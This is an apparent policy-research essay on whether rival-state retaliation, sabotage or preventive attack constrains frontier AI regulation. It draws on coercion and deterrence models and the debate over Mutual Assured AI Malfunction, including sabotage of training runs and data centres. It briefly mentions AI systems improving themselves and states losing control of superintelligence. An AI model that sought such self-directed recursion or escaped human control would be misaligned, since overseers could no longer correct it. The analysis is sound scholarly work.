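# Does the risk of intervention by a rival state constrain how governments regulate frontier AI?

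## What the question asks and how an unseen constraint can be detected

On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule. It extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by parties on the department's Entity List, which names the foreign firms and bodies to which exports need a licence. Six weeks later the department suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals in exchange, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

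The episode is a small example of how governments might hold back from regulating frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day) because a rival state might retaliate. If that happens often, the rival partly sets the limits of AI policy, and some proposals will fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. Officials who cite the foreign threat may simply be making excuses if it happens rarely. It is hard to tell which is the case, because a government that gives way early enough leaves very little evidence.

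### Measures, interventions and two look-alikes

A governance measure is a government decision on who may build, buy, run or release AI systems and chips. The most familiar kind is export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses. Limits on cloud computing close a gap in these controls, since a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent time on one. Safety laws impose duties on developers, such as testing a model before release. A pause stops frontier development temporarily, and state control puts one or more developers under government direction.

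*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the drastic end of this range. Two of its scenarios are a worldwide, coordinated halt to frontier AI, where it rates the risk of war as low, and a US national project that races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere, where it rates the risk as high. These ratings are judgements that rest on no data, but the contrast is plausible because a rival's reason to intervene depends on how the measure affects it. An export control takes something away from the rival, and a national project may threaten its security. A domestic safety law mostly slows the country that passes it, so a rival has little reason to punish that country unless the law also binds the rival's own companies.

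Rival-state intervention is a deliberate act by a rival government to stop, punish or reshape another government's measure. It comes in four forms:

- Economic retaliation cuts off goods or markets. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for widening American chip controls, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) recounts.
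- Legal countermeasures turn a state's own law on the other side's companies, through an investigation, say, or a blacklist.
- Covert sabotage could mean a cyberattack on the computers that train a model, or tampering with their supply of chips or power. It is the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by being able to wreck them.
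- Armed attack would mean a strike on a data centre or a chip factory.

Economic and legal retaliation usually follows something a government has done or announced. A rival state can also use sabotage or attack preventively, to stop a government from gaining power, so that government might face them before its project has harmed anyone.

Two other pressures can produce the same retreat from regulation, and people often confuse them with intervention. One is competitive pressure, which is reluctance to regulate for fear that a rival will pull ahead, whether or not the rival responds to the measure or even notices it. Distinguishing it from intervention matters for choosing a remedy as well as for identifying the cause. Suppose that American legislators drop a bill on testing before release because they expect Chinese laboratories to catch up while American ones wait for approval. A promise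 from Beijing to test Chinese models in the same way might revive the bill, but a promise not to retaliate would not, because Beijing has threatened nobody.

Pressure can also come from an ally. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo drawing on a June 2026 expert workshop, reports that after the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, the main reaction abroad was concern that Washington held a "kill switch" over the use of AI models. A friendly government that softened its AI law to keep access to American models would be acting on fear of how a partner, rather than a rival, might respond.

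### Chips, data centres and minerals

Frontier AI is exposed to interference because it depends on physical goods from very few suppliers. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher note, and developers house them in large data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print their finest features. Export controls are workable because a government with authority over one of these steps can deny chips to a whole country by issuing a rule.

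The same concentration would help a saboteur. Barnett and Scher think AI projects are probably both visible and open to sabotage as long as training needs so many chips, though they warn that this could change. A method that trained strong models on fewer chips, or spread the work over many small sites, would make both export controls and sabotage less effective.

China can retaliate further up the supply chain, through the materials it supplies. Gallium, germanium and antimony are used in products ranging from semiconductors to satellites and military equipment. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, drawing on US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, puts China's share of world output at 99 per cent for primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent for natural graphite and 36 per cent for mined antimony. The Geological Survey also ranks China as the leading producer and exporter of germanium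 metal, but doesn't give a share.

These shares do not all carry the same threat. A buyer that loses Chinese gallium has almost no other supplier at first, whereas nearly two-thirds of the world's mined antimony comes from other countries, though mining shares do not show who refines the ore. Rare earths, which are used in the magnets of motors and weapons, also give China leverage. China's side of the 2025 bargain indicates how far its controls had reached. The National Law Review (2025) reports that Beijing was to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers around the world, which in effect removed certain controls it had kept since 2023.

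How long such leverage lasts is uncertain. The Stanford FSI memo suggests that a country may be able to use its hold on scarce resources, or threaten to, only once before its customers find other suppliers. The memo is mostly about middle powers that want assured access to AI, but the reasoning applies to China too. Beijing therefore has a motive to hold its leverage in reserve, and while it does, there is no supply cut-off to count.

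### Why a working threat leaves no event

The political scientist Carl Friedrich illustrated the general problem with a story about the British Foreign Office. Someone asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which opinion had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought this answer missed nearly all of the influence. Officials discussed almost every day how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and they avoided reversals by guessing these reactions correctly. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions. An anticipated reaction is a response that a government expects from another actor and adjusts to in advance.

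Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power has two faces, one that shows in decisions, where an observer can see who wins, and another that shows in what never comes up for decision. Their 1963 sequel, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called the second face "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and institutions.

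They also pointed out an awkward consequence of Friedrich's rule. If a president sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like, Congress will pass them all, and an observer who counts victories will credit the president with a power he lacks. Counting Chinese reprisals against American AI rules can mislead in the same way. A low count might mean that Beijing is weak or indifferent, but it might equally mean that Washington writes only the rules it expects Beijing to tolerate.

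Research on economic sanctions has worked the problem out in more detail. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) describes one state, the sender, threatening to disrupt trade unless another state, the target, meets a demand. If the target refuses, the sender must either back down or carry out the threat, in which case both lose trade they wanted to keep. A target that would rather concede than be sanctioned therefore does best to concede before the sanctions start. If both sides knew everything about each other and could divide the disputed matter as finely as they liked, sanctions would never happen, because the sender would threaten only when it was sure to succeed, and the target would then give in.

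Real governments misjudge each other's resolve, distrust each other's promises and quarrel over things they cannot split, so some sanctions go ahead. But these are disproportionately cases in which the threat had already failed. The standard dataset at the time put the success rate of sanctions at 34 per cent, and a critical reassessment by the political scientist Robert Pape cut it to 5 per cent. Only five of the dataset's 116 cases had ended at the threat stage, and four of those were coded as complete successes. Drezner instead studied American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where he could observe threats as well as sanctions. A significant number of these disputes ended before any sanction began, and they brought significantly larger concessions than those in which the United States imposed sanctions.

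This evidence applies only in part to AI. The United States applied the pressure in Drezner's tests, but in disputes over chips it is often the target, and a target of that size can retaliate. Drezner could also count only threats that someone had made, so a government that adjusts to an unspoken threat would be missing from his data too.

Even the crises we can observe may give a misleading picture of whether threats work. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises in which a state tried to deter an attack on a third country, and judged that the threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history, accepted only ten of the cases as deterrence, and found at most two successes. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that both pairs had overlooked how crises begin. A challenger that expects firm resistance starts a crisis only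 if it badly wants what is at stake. The most credible threats will therefore tend to fail most often once a crisis has begun, even if they prevent a great many crises from beginning.

In AI policy, the challenger is the government that adopts a measure despite expecting a reprisal. It will tend to do this for the measures it values most, so its refusal to back down afterwards is poor evidence about the measures it valued less and never announced. In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal were harsher about books that used case studies of crises to declare deterrence theory a failure, arguing that the books' methods of inference were so biased that their tests were worthless.

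### Five tests

It would be a mistake to conclude that fear of rivals must be everywhere because nobody can see it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, objected that their concept fails to separate issues that somebody has covertly suppressed from issues that the general bias of a political system leaves out, and that it does not help empirical work. The objection is fair. There are many ordinary reasons why an AI law might not exist. Five tests help to separate a foreign constraint from these:

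1. The measure was ready. A government had drafted, announced or adopted it, or had at least the legal power and a stated intention to act.
2. The rival had the means to respond and had signalled that it would.
3. The government dropped, delayed or narrowed the measure.
4. Records or officials give the expected response as the reason.
5. Domestic lobbying, cost or competitive pressure does not explain the outcome as well.

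The requirement that a measure be ready excludes the purest nondecisions, such as a proposal that an official abandons before writing anything down, so the cases that meet it will understate the constraint by an unknown amount. Without the requirement, though, almost any absent policy could count as a result of foreign pressure.

The requirement of means and a signal follows from Bachrach and Baratz's account of power. For a threat to give one party power over another, the threatened party must know what the other wants, regard the sanction as a real loss, value what it would lose above what it would gain by going ahead, and believe that the threat is not idle. The US remote access rule of November 2026 covers data centres abroad that give Chinese and other restricted companies large amounts of computing power. China's Commerce Ministry said that the restrictions violated understandings between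 the two countries' leaders and warned of countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. This reaction meets at least the first condition, and the minerals ban of 2024 is a reason to take the warning seriously.

Governments can also misjudge how a rival will react. Bachrach and Baratz suggested a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases in which someone gives way to avoid a sanction that the other side never meant to impose. A government that shelves an AI measure for this reason has still held back, but it did so because of its own mistaken forecast, so better intelligence or reassurance from the rival might be enough to change its mind.

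Evidence of motive is the hardest to get. Drezner points out that both governments in a successful case of coercion have reasons to keep quiet: the target does not want its voters or other states to know that it gave in, and the sender wants to preserve its victory. Official texts may not help. The notice that suspended the Affiliates Rule does not mention China, and the Commerce Department gave no substantive public reason when it extended the suspension in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Such silence doesn't show whether foreign pressure changed the policy, so researchers have to rely more on negotiators' statements and the timing of each side's moves. They can also mistake an excuse for a constraint, since an official who never liked a rule may find the foreign threat a respectable reason to drop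 it.

Domestic explanations need the same scrutiny. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a sentry who levels his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man halts, and the sentry seems to have exercised power. But if the man is a trained soldier who obeys sentries as a matter of course, he would have stopped for an unarmed one, so the gun doesn't explain why he halted. It is easy to make the same mistake about American chip policy, because Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, vocally opposes strict export controls. If an administration would have loosened the controls anyway because it agreed with Huang, a threat from Beijing doesn't explain its decision.

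## Models of when a foreign threat changes a government's policy

A government adopts a measure if the benefit exceeds the probability of retaliation multiplied by the harm it would cause. This simple rule covers much of how a threat of retaliation can affect policy. Officials act on their own estimate of the probability, which may be far from what the rival actually plans.

For example, suppose an export control is worth 10 to a government, retaliation would do damage of 30, and officials put the chance of retaliation at 0.4. The expected damage is 12, more than the control is worth, so they shelve it. If a stockpile of minerals cut the damage from retaliation to 20, the expected damage would fall to 8 and they would go ahead, even though the rival's intentions had not changed.

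Dividing the benefit by the cost gives the highest chance of retaliation that the government will accept, which is one in three without the stockpile and one in two with it. The government would drop a measure worth only 1 if it faced even a 4 per cent chance of the same 30-point loss. It can also give way partially, by choosing a narrower control. If that control is worth 6 and lowers the chance of retaliation to 0.1, its expected cost without a stockpile is 3, which leaves a net gain of 3. The full control yields only 2, even with the stockpile, so a government that follows the rule will publish the narrower version.

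Competitive pressure, or the fear of falling behind, lowers the benefit of a measure but does not change the harm from retaliation. If officials conclude that the control would lose their own chip firms so many customers that it is worth only 7, the stockpile is no longer enough to justify it.

### When retaliation is believable

The figure of 0.4 should depend on how much the rival would lose by retaliating. A state that stops selling minerals loses the sales, its reputation as a supplier and some of its influence over future buyers. Suppose these losses total 8 and a reversal of the export control is worth 20 to the rival. If a cut-off has an even chance of forcing the reversal, the expected gain is 10, which exceeds the losses, so the threat is believable. If buyers would respond by opening mines elsewhere, adding 4 to the rival's losses, the total of 12 would exceed the expected gain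 and the rival would be better off not carrying out the threat.

*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) models governments that weigh the conflicts they expect in future as well as the immediate cost of disrupting trade. A rival that expects many more disputes may carry out a threat at a loss, because backing down would weaken its position in them. Its target reasons the same way and becomes less willing to concede. The model therefore predicts long deadlocks when both sides expect further conflict and cannot divide what they are arguing about. Export controls are fairly easy to divide, since they can cover more or fewer chips and firms, which leaves room for a deal even between governments that expect to quarrel for decades.

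Governments also retaliate for reasons other than winning concessions. Some scholars explain sanctions as punishment, or as a way to satisfy a public that wants its leaders to act. A rival with such motives might retaliate even if it expected the other government to keep its policy.

Officials cannot learn how determined a rival is by asking. As Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a state with weak resolve has good reason to sound resolute, so a signal is informative only if a less determined state would be unwilling to send it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such statements had little effect in Berlin. By the same logic, a Chinese threat of countermeasures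 should worry Washington less than a minerals licensing system that is already losing Chinese exporters sales.

Drezner's study of 195 American disputes gives an idea of how many successful threats are missing from records of imposed sanctions. He counted a threat as successful only if the target changed its conduct, not if it merely promised to.

| American demand | Disputes that ended at the threat | Success rate | Disputes that reached sanctions | Success rate |
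|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Core labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The United States won significant concessions in 115 of these disputes, and 90 of the 115 ended without sanctions. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would have found only the other 25 successes.

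This doesn't show that threats work better than sanctions, because the disputes that ended early may have been the easier ones. For trade barriers, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance even at the 10 per cent level. Drezner's count may omit both governments that gave way to unspoken threats and cases in which the United States made no threat because it expected one to fail. Still, if Chinese threats work at all like American ones, most of China's successes will not appear in a list of its reprisals.

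### Leverage over hubs and suppliers

How much damage a rival can do depends partly on its place in the networks that carry money, data and goods. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because new users join where most others already are. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, pointed out that companies build hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it against other states. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage. In a dispute over AI rules, the state that controls a hub could use this advantage to make a policy it dislikes more damaging to the government that adopts it.

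A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can use that authority. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers, with the internet. Together, the United States and its allies could gather information from SWIFT and exclude other states from it. The United States could make internet companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to force them to shut out a whole country.

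American chip controls fit this theory well because the few dominant chip firms are the hubs, and export licensing lets the government legally close them to others. Chinese minerals fit it less well. Farrell and Newman set aside commodities that many suppliers sell without any network, and they distinguish power over a network from a buyer's dependence on one seller with no substitute. Gallium is close to that kind of dependence, while antimony is closer to an ordinary commodity. The distinction affects how long the leverage lasts, because leaving a hub usually requires many users to move together, whereas a manufacturer that uses gallium needs only one other supplier, if somebody is willing to build the plant.

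Using either kind of leverage tends to weaken it. After a cut-off, even buyers who were not targeted know that the supply is unsafe, and higher prices help to pay for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications behind international trade and planned to use it against its enemies. Germany responded to British control of the submarine cables by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman therefore raise the "potential overuse" of such tools as a question for policy. In the numerical example, the cost of retaliation could fall from 30 to 20 because the rival's previous embargo had pushed buyers to prepare, just as easily as because of their own foresight. Frequent threats will also lead buyers to seek alternatives, even if the rival never carries them out. The same applies to the United States, because each new chip control gives Chinese firms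 another reason to develop substitutes.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

Preventive action needs a different model, because the rival is responding to an expected shift in power. Fearon argued that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit power it gains later.

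Fearon's model has a rising government and a rival in relative decline. In every period they divide a prize worth 1, which could stand for territory, influence or anything else in dispute. The rising government proposes a division, and the rival either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides how to divide the prize from then on. In this illustration, both sides value all future periods together at 4 times the present one, so the prize is worth 5 over all periods, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

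A rival with a 0.5 chance of winning now can expect 2.4 from fighting, which is half of 5 minus the cost of 0.1. Suppose its chance will fall to 0.1 next period and stay there. It would then accept 0.08 of the prize in each period rather than fight, so the rising government will offer no more than that. Even if the rising government gives up the entire prize in the first period, peace is worth only 1 plus 4 times 0.08, or about 1.3, so the rival attacks now. If its chance will fall only to 0.4, the rival can expect 0.38 in each later period. Peace is then worth up to 1 plus 4 times 0.38, or about 2.5, and the rival has no reason to attack. In this example, the rival attacks if its chance will fall below about 0.37.

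In Fearon's general condition, the rival attacks if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)², where p₁ is the rising government's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance after the shift, c is the rival's cost of war, and δ is the weight of the next period relative to the present one (0.8 here). For the steep fall, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.004, so the rival attacks.

An equal division in every period would be worth 2.5 to each government, slightly more than either could get from war. But the rising government cannot commit to that division, and its rival knows it will want a larger share once it is stronger. Neither has misread the other's motives. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and it need not expect an invasion.

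Fearon uses Russia before the First World War as an example. German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it follow a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise of restraint there would have been unenforceable, because Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat bolder policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon doesn't think that this alone produced the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, but their fear of a stronger Russia made them much more willing to risk war.

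*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalised the result by showing that bargaining breaks down when the shift of power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, the value the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the whole stream is worth 5 and each government could secure 2.4 by force, so the surplus is 0.2. Powell measures the shift as the discounted value of what the rising government could secure by force in the next period, minus what it could secure by force now. The shift is 1.1 for the fall to 0.1, several times the surplus, and slightly below zero for the fall to 0.4.

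The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size, because the rising government can concede at most one period's prize at a time. If the rival's chance of winning fell by 0.1 in each of four periods, from 0.5 to 0.1, the rising government could keep the peace by conceding 0.88 of the prize at first, then 0.78, 0.68 and 0.58, and 0.08 in each period after that. The rival would end up as weak as in the first case, but it would never do better by fighting.

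Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Advanced chips may pose a similar problem. If they matter as much to national power as advocates of export controls believe, a government that relaxes the controls to avoid retaliation also strengthens its rival for the next dispute. Powell shows that such concessions need not lead to war when each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, because the two sides can keep adjusting. War becomes a danger when a single concession shifts the balance sharply.

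### How far the assumptions hold for AI

The example assumes that both governments know how far power will shift, but nobody knows this about AI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that leaders might attack because they wrongly expect a rival's breakthrough. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that uncertainty can also make a promise of restraint easier to accept. More information doesn't always make war less likely. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Letting a rival inspect an AI project could calm the rival if it has overestimated what the project can do, but would confirm its fears if they were accurate.

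In the model, the rising state also cannot make a believable promise of restraint. Fearon mentions that one way around this is for the state to limit or give away some of the sources of its new strength. In the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A government ahead in AI could in principle share chips or models for the same purpose, but it would have to do so before the shift in power, while its rivals could still act.

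The model also assumes that victory settles the division of the prize for good. Sabotage of a data centre might only delay a project, and the rival would soon face the same choice again. The less an attack achieves, the more the figure of 2.4 overstates its value. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly criticise commitment-problem theories for not explaining how fighting solves the problem unless it destroys one of the states.

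The result in the example also depends on the rival losing little from war. If its losses were 2 instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth only 0.5, and a rival facing the steep fall would prefer the single period of full control that the rising government can offer. Between nuclear powers, an attack that risked escalation could bring far greater losses than that. The losses from a covert operation might be small enough to attract a government that would never consider open war, which is a reason to treat sabotage and armed attack separately.

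Even where all the conditions hold, the model can't forecast a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why war broke out in one case is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The models are more useful for predicting which governments and measures should face more pressure than others.

### What the two models predict

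The threat of retaliation should lead governments whose industries rely heavily on the rival's goods or markets to drop or narrow more measures than governments with stockpiles and other suppliers, even when the measures are alike. Trade volume alone is a poor guide to this pressure, because heavy trade also makes retaliation expensive for the rival. Pressure should be greatest when the government would lose much from a break and the rival would lose little. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, an article on American foreign aid, reviews research consistent with this, which finds that threats of severe costs are far more effective and that economic ties between the two states affect whether a threat is credible. If exposed governments were no more cautious than sheltered ones, domestic politics or competitive pressure would better explain weak AI rules.

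Preventive action should depend on the size and speed of the expected power shift, and much less on trade. The measures most likely to provoke it are those expected to give one state a sudden and lasting lead, such as a national project to build AI far beyond anything its rivals have. An export control could add to the danger if it widened that lead quickly. Under the model, a rival has no reason to attack over a domestic safety law or a pause, because neither is expected to create such a lead.

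## Arguments and exercises about sabotage of AI projects

The model of preventive attack leaves open whether an AI project could shift power enough to be worth attacking, and whether an attack would stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could shift power that much and that an attack would stop it. The paper
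 gave MAIM its name and its fullest defence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

### The case for MAIM

If only one state had superintelligence, it would threaten its rivals whether or not it could control the AI. If it kept control, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, perhaps including some that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. If it lost control, the AI might endanger every country. Rivals also could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, because they would have no way to hold the state to it (the commitment problem).

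Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. A small lead could then become a very large one. If research sped up tenfold, a country that started six months before its rival would make as much progress in that time as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

The rival could interfere in several ways, which the paper arranges as an escalation ladder:

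1. Espionage, to learn how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or power supply.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Starting at the bottom gives the other government a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile.

Hendrycks and colleagues say this is already the situation between the leading AI powers, and call MAIM the "default regime". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. It adds that intelligence agencies and cyber commands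 need little encouragement, since their job includes spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

If this is right, foreign states already limit the choices of a government that is considering a national AI project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the regime involves limiting AI development at home as well as coercing rivals to do the same. Fear of sabotage could therefore make a government more willing to restrict its own developers, whereas fear of losing access to minerals makes it less willing to restrict exports.

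MIRI also asks why, apart from export controls, no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress have been seen yet. Successful deterrence could be the reason, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments understand the MAIM dynamic yet in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They also criticize the original paper for not clearly separating its prediction of how states will behave from its advice on how they should.

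### Whether a rival could see the danger

A threat to sabotage dangerous projects works only if the state making it can tell which ones are dangerous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that the United States and China probably could not do this reliably. Chips and data centres are easiest to count from outside, but progress can also come from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

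Speed makes the problem worse, since a breakthrough could be over before an intelligence service understood it. The service would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models at the time, some of them at several sites. Spying to check on a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods, so closer surveillance could itself start a confrontation.

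Even a fairly good intelligence service could make many mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are close to superintelligence, and that the service recognises 90 per cent of those but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of the other 190. It would raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false, and it would miss one dangerous project.

A rival could also understand a project well and not find it threatening. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will monitor American AI closely and says that American security probably could not prevent this. It also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. If their view prevailed, Beijing might have no reason to threaten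 anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They argue that any race to superintelligence carries this danger and that MAIM's proposals, such as inspections and regular talks about which projects are unacceptable, would reduce it. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave a rival time to act.

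Abandoning MAIM would not make AI projects easier to see. But the reply supports a future regime with inspections, which do not exist yet. Without them, the present situation looks more like a risk of blunders than a working deterrent.

### Where the red line would be

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which depends on an unmistakable event. A government can see a nuclear attack coming, knows who launched it and can almost certainly retaliate. AI development has no comparable event. If American systems improve a little every month, China may never be able to identify a month in which the United States has gone too far.

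Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line for sabotage at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy. MIRI objects that this is very late. AI that writes software without supervision is an ordinary commercial product, and AI that improves itself may be a short step beyond that. An earlier line would be hard to draw because frontier models improve at many things together, so a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can make a finished one more capable by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge a model's capabilities from outside the project.

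MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But if a state needs inspections to tell whether its rival has crossed the line, it can't make a precise threat in order to get them. It would have to make a broader threat, such as to attack projects that may be harmless, and its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

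In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has brought down the power grid. Courts also enforce standards such as "reasonable" conduct without defining them exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, means too little to serve as a useful threshold. They expect governments to clarify their limits through talks or, if those fail, through early, limited sabotage that serves as a warning.

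The comparison with the power grid holds only partly. The threshold for attacks on the grid is vague, but a blackout is easy to observe. A recursion would take place inside a company's data centre and might resemble the previous month's work. There could also be many reasons why no rival has attacked the grid. Vague threats can make governments cautious, but with AI, both the limit and whether anyone had crossed it would be unclear.

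### Delay and denial

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a government that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off because the other side would inflict harm elsewhere. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly deterrence by denial, so its deterrent effect depends on how reliably it would work.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would work reliably. Developers track a model's performance and save copies throughout training, so they can return to the last good version if somebody corrupts a run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware varies more and has many different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by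 a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Even if sabotage usually succeeded, the threat of it might not deter a government. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, another RAND critique, argued that a government which gives up its project loses essentially the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 5, and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Going ahead has an expected value of 10 minus 5, while giving up yields nothing. To deter this government, the threat must include some further punishment worth more than 5.

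Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. That state would expect sabotage, so it would have to spend resources on protection instead of research, and developers might avoid the riskiest methods, especially recursion. If the state hardened its project, refused to talk and ignored smaller attacks, its rivals would at least know what they were facing. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would persist under these conditions.

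The claim that sabotage can delay a rival's AI project is more modest than the claim that it can deny the rival superintelligence, and easier to believe. Even a delay might matter a great deal if it lasted long enough for the saboteur to catch up. For AI regulation, though, this means fear of sabotage is more likely to change the pace and design of a national project than to prevent a government from starting one.

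### Escalation

A government considering sabotage also has to consider how others would respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and American leaders might treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff. Most governments currently regard training an AI model as normal business and would see a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

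Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American policy on cyberattacks as an example of a vague threat that works. But if it does work, it should also discourage China from mounting a cyberattack on an important American data centre, and MAIM depends on China threatening such an attack.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer concerns about escalation partly by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think the alternative is worse, because a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. In their view, an agreed ladder of smaller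 steps would give it other options.

In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf, so such sites can be targets in wartime. The strikes are not evidence for MAIM, because hitting a company's data centres during a war is different from attacking to stop an AI programme.

### How likely is a preventive war?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) pointed out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a state has reason to build it first, and its rival has reason to fight rather than lose the race. They concluded that the assumptions behind an American race imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy.

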